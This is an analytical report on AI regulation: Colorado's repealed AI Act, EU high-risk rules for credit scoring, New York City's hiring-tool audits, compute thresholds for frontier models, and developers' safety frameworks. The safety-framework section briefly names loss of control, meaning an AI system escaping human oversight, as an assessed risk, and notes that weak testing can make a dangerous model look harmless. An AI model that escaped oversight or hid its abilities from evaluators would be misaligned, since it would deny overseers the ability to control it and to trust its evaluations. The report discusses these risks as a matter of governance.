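The Act's main duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

The lender in the loan example would have needed a risk management programme that set out its principles and procedures in writing and named the staff responsible. The state would have judged the programme partly against a recognised standard, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The lender would also have had to write an impact assessment for its model, repeat it at least once a year, and update it within 90 days of any substantial change. The assessment would have had to cover the model's purpose, data, outputs and performance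 measures, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the lender had done about that risk.

The act also required the lender to check once a year that the model was not causing discrimination, and to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the model had done so. The lender would have had to tell applicants in advance that it was using AI. It would have had to give anyone it refused the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible. The developer's main duty was to give the lender documents on the model's training data, its limitations and how it had been tested for discrimination.

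Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and the court would presume that a company that had met all these requirements had used reasonable care. If the lender had a complete file but approved Black applicants at 0.70 times the rate of white applicants, the attorney general would have had to show that it had not used reasonable care despite the file. The file might not have contained the 0.70 ratio, since the lender had to report "any metrics" it used and could have reported only its AUC. The yearly check would have been hard to do honestly without comparing groups, but the Act did not prescribe a method.

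The word "unlawful" also made the Act depend on other laws. Federal credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026, three weeks after the Act was due to take effect, so the state would have needed another statute to show that a gap in car loans was illegal.

### The case for and against repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act reluctantly. He told legislators that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" important to the state and asked them to revise it before it took effect, according to CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that he objected to the Act's "complex compliance regime". Companies made the same complaint. A landlord with 60 employees that bought a tenant-screening tool would have needed a risk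 programme and yearly assessments, since the exemption covered only firms with fewer than 50 employees.

Attempts to amend the Act failed twice in 2025, and the state postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, xAI accused the state of violating free speech and equal protection, and the US Department of Justice asked to join the case. An obvious target for the equal protection argument was the Act's definition of discrimination, which exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the Act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred him from doing so.

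EPIC regretted the loss of the duty of care and the testing requirements. It also objected that the replacement exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems, and that Coloradans still cannot sue a company for breaking it. The 2024 Act did not allow private lawsuits either.

The companies' complaint about cost is plausible, but no company ever had to comply, so nobody measured the Act's costs or benefits. Most of the burden also came from duties that a careful lender would largely perform anyway. The stronger criticism is that the Act required extensive documentation without specifying what result was good enough.

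### What remains from 2027

Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the court's order also covers this replacement law until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction xAI said it would seek, so the lawsuit could still delay enforcement.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
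|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that the company uses such a system | Required | Required |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons and the system's part in them | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
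| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The surviving duties help individuals more than they help anyone examine the whole system. The seasonal worker whom the lender refused because of an out-of-date job file would learn that software had influenced the decision, and she could ask where her data came from and have the file corrected. An impact assessment could easily have missed her problem. But correcting her file leaves the supplier's other files unchanged, and the law does not let people correct a prediction or a score, so the right to correct data does not help an applicant whose data are accurate but whose group the model misjudges.

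She could still ask for human review. The 2026 law defines this more strictly than the rules on health insurers do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. But the lender has to offer review only where it is commercially reasonable, which could undo much of that. Suppose a review costs the lender $25 and one in ten leads to a loan with an expected profit of $186. Each review then brings in $18.60 on average, less than it costs, and the lender could argue that offering reviews is not commercially reasonable. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying these rights.

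Enforcement will be light. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, a requirement that expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one full-time employee.

Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance law count as complying with the new law in their insurance business, as they did under the 2024 Act, even though the insurance law still has no test. Most of the new law's duties also do not apply to organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers. A tool like nH Predict would therefore fall largely outside the new law.

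### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union still intends to require most of what Colorado dropped. Its AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others are for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and policing. The list's entries for essential services include judging whether people are creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Car insurance pricing is not on the list. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the European Commission's guidelines confirm that a system that scores people's credit is high-risk whatever else it does.

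Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A lender that builds its own model is a provider.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use, estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, and add any that emerge after launch. It must then reduce these risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal.

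Article 10 requires the data used for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The requirement that data be representative could catch a failure that a ban on using race would miss. If all 40,000 of the lender's records come from years when jobs were plentiful, an authority could object that they do not represent the conditions in which the model will operate.

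Under a 2026 amendment, European providers may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. US lenders generally have to guess race from surnames and addresses when they check for bias.

Before launch, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and insurance, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration of the result. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

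None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for safety components in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include a compute threshold, have a separate timetable.

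The EU also exempts systems already in use. Suppose two lenders each build their own credit model, and one starts using its model on 1 November 2027 and the other on 3 December. The December lender has to meet every requirement, but the November lender can keep its model indefinitely without any high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Lenders could disagree with the authorities about whether yearly retraining on new loan records counts as such a change. If both lenders had bought the same product from one vendor, the December lender would be exempt too, provided the product's design had not changed since November. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

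### When a regulator should ask for a plan

Colorado and the EU both chose what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, the approach behind the hygiene plans for meat plants. They explain that it suits cases where firms differ too much for one remedy and the harm is hard to measure. A meat plant, for example, knows its own production line far better than an inspector does, and nobody can test everything it produces. If firms are much alike and the regulator knows what works, it can instead prescribe the remedy, such as a particular filter on every chimney. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it.

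By this reasoning, lending needs both planning rules and direct tests. Errors in a supplier's job files differ from lender to lender and are hard to see from outside, so it makes sense to require each lender to look for them. Differences in approval rates are easier to measure, at least where the lender records race, so a direct test suits them better than a planning rule.

Coglianese and Lazer also warn that firms use their freedom well only when they have a reason to. A meat company that poisons its customers loses business, but a lender that wrongly refuses a few hundred good borrowers loses some profit and may never find out. Regulators therefore need to supervise the lender's planning more closely.

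Neither the Colorado Act nor the EU's high-risk duties have bound anybody, so evidence that planning rules work has to come from elsewhere. Some of the best is in the economist Lori Bennear's 2007 paper, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to study how they might use or release less and to write a plan, but the states generally did not force factories to carry the plans out. Bennear compared about 31,000 plants across the country, before and after the laws began. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to avoid creating pollution.

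The effect lasted about six years and then faded, possibly because planning reveals cheap improvements that firms can make only once, or because later plans become routine copies of earlier ones. If AI rules follow the same course, a lender's first impact assessment would achieve much more than its seventh.

Her study relied on a federal programme under which factories report their releases every year, whether or not their state requires a plan. The figures are self-reported, but they gave her a common measure of results. Lenders file no equivalent reports for most loans other than mortgages, and the 2024 Colorado Act exempted impact assessments from public records requests. If the Act had taken effect, researchers would have struggled to learn whether it changed anything.

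### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a narrower rule since July 2023. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the tool's selection rate for each sex and ethnic group with the rate for the group it selects most often, which gives a ratio like the lender's 0.70. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

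For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone. Someone looking at an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether it has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

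Those searches took place within a year of the law's start, but the problem continued. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls were misrouted.

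Weak enforcement, which a better-run department could fix, explains some of this. The employers' power to classify their own tools is harder to fix. The EU has a milder version of the same problem. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list may still conclude that it is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasons, which authorities can request, and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation removed the summary of those reasons from the database, so the public can no longer read them. Credit scorers have little room to use this exception, because it excludes systems that profile individuals, but the maker of a tool that sorts job applications into folders might try.

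### What a complete file can leave out

Suppose the lender records its 0.70 ratio, lists "quarterly monitoring" as its response, and finds the same ratio every quarter. It has planned, tested, documented and reviewed, but no additional applicant has received a loan. Under the EU's rules, an authority could object that monitoring is not a measure against the risk, but only after reviewing the file. The lender's lawyers may also prefer vague wording, since a clear record of a known gap could help an applicant who sues.

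A planning rule also depends on which risks the planners think of. The lender's staff might list discrimination, hacking and gradual loss of accuracy, yet never ask how their supplier records seasonal work. The law also limits which harms they have to consider. Colorado's impact assessments covered only discrimination, so a lender could have completed one perfectly for a model that would approve unaffordable loans in the next recession. The EU's list of health, safety and fundamental rights is broader, but unaffordable debt does not fit easily under any of the three. The EU rules would have to catch that failure through their requirements that data be of good quality or that a system be accurate enough for its purpose.

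The largest gap is that the company usually decides what counts as an acceptable result. Two European lenders could have models that both approve one ethnic group at 0.70 times the rate of another. If one lender had set a minimum of 0.90 before testing and the other 0.65, the first would fail its own test and have to change its model, while the second would pass. Article 9 requires thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose but sets no number. New York's law sets none either, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.55 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the figure might help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim.

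Technical standards could narrow the range of thresholds that European companies can defend. Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so many will adopt whatever the standards contain. If the standards describe only how to choose a threshold, the two lenders will still get opposite results.

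## Compute thresholds for frontier models

The EU decides whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk based on its purpose. That approach works badly for a frontier model, which has no single purpose. Lawmakers who wanted extra scrutiny of the most powerful models therefore set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin.

### Why lawmakers chose computing power

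The main reason is that models generally improve as developers use more computation to train them. Scaling laws describe this relationship mathematically. Researchers train models of different sizes and measure each one's loss, which is its error when it predicts text that was not in its training data. The results usually fit a curve such as

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is training compute, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the results. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. A developer gets the full benefit only if it increases the model's size and the amount of data together.

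Lower loss tends to bring new abilities, though less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then did much better once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking. A model that gets three digits of a four-digit answer right still scores zero, so steady progress can look sudden. Even if they are right, a developer cannot tell from the loss alone when a model will become able to do something dangerous, which is a reason to test every model above a certain size.

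Computation also has practical advantages as a legal trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. A company that rents out chips could confirm how much computation it sold without seeing the model. Computation on this scale is expensive, so most small firms and universities fall below the threshold. By the paper's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in that time would take about 53,000 of them.

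### Estimating a training run

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of its model and of its data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers call a model's weights its parameters. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore roughly

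training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large language models that use all their parameters for every token. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need a different calculation.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is

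6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

The smaller model falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the larger one exceeds it. With this much training data, a model would cross the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's threshold of 10^26 operations at about 1.1 trillion.

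The developer can check the result by multiplying the number of chips it uses by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes that it achieves half of that. At this rate, about 4,700 chips would take 90 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model.

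The Commission asks for estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. An error that large would not move either example across the threshold. But for a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^24, and a 30 per cent error could mean that the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The EU also counts computation used to improve the model after the main training run. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning, the total would reach 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

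All these figures come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no regulator has an independent technical way to verify them, so the outside checks that Heim and Koessler describe are possible but not yet in use.

### The EU, US and California lines

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm.

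A developer can contest the presumption by showing, for example with test results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 operations. This power can reach models that a fixed threshold misses, but the Commission would have to find them itself or learn of them from its scientific panel, because developers do not have to notify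 it of models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

The first compute threshold in force anywhere came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their protections against theft of the model and the results of adversarial testing. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used a compute threshold, but the state later enacted SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations.

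| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, in operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Parameters needed to cross it with 15 trillion tokens | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the developer can contest | Reports to the federal government | Model meets the legal definition of a frontier model |
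| Status in December 2026 | In force; the Commission can fine developers | Revoked | In force |

The EU's duties for model developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

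### How many models cross each line

The research institute Epoch AI has published a list, ending in mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. In a later summary, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 and calls it the largest known training run. More models have certainly passed each threshold since the list ended, but nobody has published a complete count.

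Even the 2025 list is uncertain, because many developers do not disclose enough to calculate a total. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It thought the figure for Claude Opus 4 was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may not have crossed California's line. It also named 22 models that it believed were below 10^25, but it could not rule out that they were above it.

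When a developer published too little, Epoch AI often inferred training compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. An outsider using only public information will therefore often be unable to tell whether a developer should have notified the Commission.

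Both thresholds are likely to cover many more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast is uncertain, since its slower and faster scenarios gave about 10 and 80 models for 2027. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26.

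This growth comes from how quickly developers scale up training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the frontier moves from one threshold to the other in about 17 months.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

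The delay creates a mismatch in the EU's rules. The Commission says the bar for "high-impact capabilities" will rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold that triggers the presumption has stayed the same. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example needed 1.8 × 10^25 operations, about a twenty-eighth of the amount for Grok 4. Its developer would have to notify the Commission but could then reasonably argue that the model is nowhere near the most advanced. If dozens of developers made that argument, the Commission would spend much of its time on the models that matter least.

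### What the count leaves out

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, most training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since changed how they build models, and in a 2025 analysis written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI identified three resulting problems for laws based on compute. Some operations add far more capability than others, the usual count leaves out some of the compute developers use, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

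Reasoning training shows that some operations can improve a model much more than others. After pre-training, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers and reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct ones. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation used for pre-training, so it would have raised the legal count by less than 10 per cent. Part of the gain in scores came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of the training alone.

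Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training computation, partly because later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of. Epoch AI reported a year later that computation for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. This weakens the case for counting only pre-training and supports the EU's decision to count later training as well, although the EU still gives every operation the same weight.

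A model can also learn from another model's outputs. The EU's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate private training text with another model, but not the compute used to train that other model. This exclusion is sensible, because adding a very large model's training compute to the total of every small model that learned from it would put them all above the threshold, including any that had learned little. But it also means that a small model's total can greatly understate what the model can do.

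Better algorithms have a similar effect on every developer at once. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements in language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate holds, a model that once needed 10^26 operations could be matched with 10^25 after about two and a half years. Some developers also have better algorithms than others. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, and that some people blame weaker algorithms.

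The count also stops before people start using the model. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on one attempt in ten. If a user lets it try 20 times and runs a test on each answer, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9^20,

or about 88 per cent. The user has paid for 20 times as much computation, but the model's training compute is the same as before. Tools such as a web browser or a place to run code add abilities in the same way. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the revoked US order attached any duty to computation at the time of use.

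Finally, a model's training compute is the same however a company uses the model. One copy may suggest recipes while another helps hospital staff decide whom to treat first, where a mistake could kill someone. The EU addresses such differences through its high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. A model can also be risky without being well known, since a developer may use its strongest model only inside the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's rules may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

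### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it as a first filter, because a regulator cannot examine every model and needs a cheap, early way to pick out those that deserve a closer look. Tests of dangerous abilities would measure risk better, but they are expensive and require a finished model. The number of users would also help, but nobody knows it before release. They argue that crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test its model, and that the test results should usually determine which safeguards the model needs.

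The criticisms above apply less to using compute as a filter than to treating it as a measure of danger. Epoch AI itself expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in models trained with close to the most compute, and suggests that regulators use compute to decide which models to scrutinise. A leading developer whose main model took 10^26 operations will be above the EU's threshold whether or not the count includes every kind of computation. The filter is least reliable for smaller models with unusual strengths. Regulators could also test some models below the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with measures of capability and numbers of users.

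Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same abilities with less computation. Cheaper computation is a reason to raise it, because it brings smaller companies above the threshold, and so is any evidence that models just above it are fairly harmless. The EU's threshold could therefore be too low for identifying the most advanced models and too high for identifying those that can do serious harm. A regulator has to choose which group the threshold should identify, and the EU's legal definition is based on the most advanced models.

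Training compute is also of little use against the harms in lending and insurance. Heim and Koessler mention biased outputs as a reason to watch large models, because more people rely on them, so any bias does more damage. But you can't tell from a model's size whether it is biased, and small models can be. Suppose the lender's loan model has 40 weights and training goes through the 30,000 records 1,000 times. At six operations for each weight and record, training takes 7.2 billion operations, less than a million-billionth of the EU's threshold. The model could still approve Black applicants at 0.70 times the rate of white applicants. Heim and Koessler say that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute.

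### The EU's summary of training data

The EU also regulates a second input to general-purpose models, their training data. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that it must be "sufficiently detailed". This duty applies far below the compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, unless it can do only a narrow task such as transcribing speech. Both models in the worked example would need a summary, even if their developers released them as open source.

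This rule gives outsiders information they can act on but, unlike the ban on race in lending, does not forbid any input. A newspaper could learn that a developer had collected text from news websites and ask whether the developer had permission. A researcher might notice that nearly all the text was in English and test the model in Estonian. For models released before August 2025, developers may leave gaps if the information is no longer available or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify those gaps.

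A summary describes sources broadly, so it will rarely show whether a particular article was included, and it gives little information about their quality. Suppose a developer accurately lists "public medical websites", but a tenth of the pages give an outdated dose for a common drug. The model might learn the old dose, the new one or both. The developer would have complied with the rule, and readers of the summary would have no reason to suspect a problem.

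## Safety frameworks for frontier developers

A compute threshold identifies the models that need scrutiny, but the developers of frontier models mostly decide what that scrutiny involves. They do this through a safety framework, a published document that says how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since created legal duties based on these frameworks.

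### From a list of dangers to a decision

A framework starts with a short list of severe risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's newest model for four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the oversight of the people responsible for it. For such risks, the developer defines capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. Google calls its levels "Critical Capability Levels".

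The report's chapter on cyberattacks follows the usual order. Google describes how attackers might use the model and assesses whether it has reached the critical level. Its testers also try to draw out the model's best performance with better instructions, tools or extra attempts, a process called elicitation, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. Outside testers examine the model as well, and Google then states its conclusions.

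Suppose a developer's safety framework says that a model reaches its cyber level if it can break into at least 20 of 40 simulated company networks without help. The model breaks into 12 in the first round of testing, and 22 after the testers give it better hacking tools. The framework now requires safeguards before release, such as blocking requests that look like attacks, watching accounts for misuse and guarding the model's weights more closely against theft. If the testers had stopped after the first round, the developer would have released the model without these safeguards and still complied with the framework, unless it specified how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities.

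The company's own leaders make the final decision to release, and they also answer for its revenue.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The fictional developer's capability threshold depends on what a model can do, unlike a compute threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares both with a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given size may be.

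Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any individual member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A regulator can use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Suppose it decides that a model may add at most two percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological weapons attack. Suppose also that experts think ten groups attempt one each year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. If the model triples each group's chance to 0.3 per cent, the total rises to about 3 per cent, which is the limit. The developer could run a trial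 in which volunteers attempt related laboratory tasks with and without the model, and add safeguards if the model comes close to tripling their success rate.

But if 50 groups try each year, the same tripling adds about nine points. Nobody knows how many groups try, and the developer has an incentive to assume a low number. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, but none of the four regimes compared below gives a figure.

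### Four sets of legal duties

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The framework must address, among other subjects, how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows the company skipped a test.

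New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's. The bill that legislators first passed would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law sets no such minimum standard for the model itself.

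The amendment weakened the law in two other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and a repeat at most $3 million. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year earns $1 million in less than an hour. The amendment also replaced a test based on computing with California's $500 million revenue test for who counts as a large developer. A start-up with little revenue would therefore have no duty to write a framework, even if it raised $2 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and built one of the most capable models in the world.

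Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The code's content requirements are the most demanding of the four. Signatories must always consider the same four risks that Google assesses, define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and not release a model if they find a risk unacceptable.

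| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Framework required | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Signatories |
| Must follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum content | List of subjects | Close to California's | Similar to California's | Four risks, measurable tiers |
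| Who sets the pass mark | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Outside check | Developer describes its use of assessors | No yearly audit | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

All four regimes let the developer set its own pass marks. If the fictional developer had set its cyber level at 30 networks instead of 20, the model that broke into 22 would have needed no extra safeguards. The developer could still have complied with all four regimes if it could give reasons for the higher number. Under the EU's code, it would have to justify the level to the Commission, while an American state could do little unless the company had lied.

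### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which let readers see how well a developer's process supports its conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of two of the reports.

The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Unanimity in a small sample is weak evidence. If 14 per cent of all staff thought the model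 could do their jobs, a random sample of 20 would contain nobody who thought so about one time in twenty.

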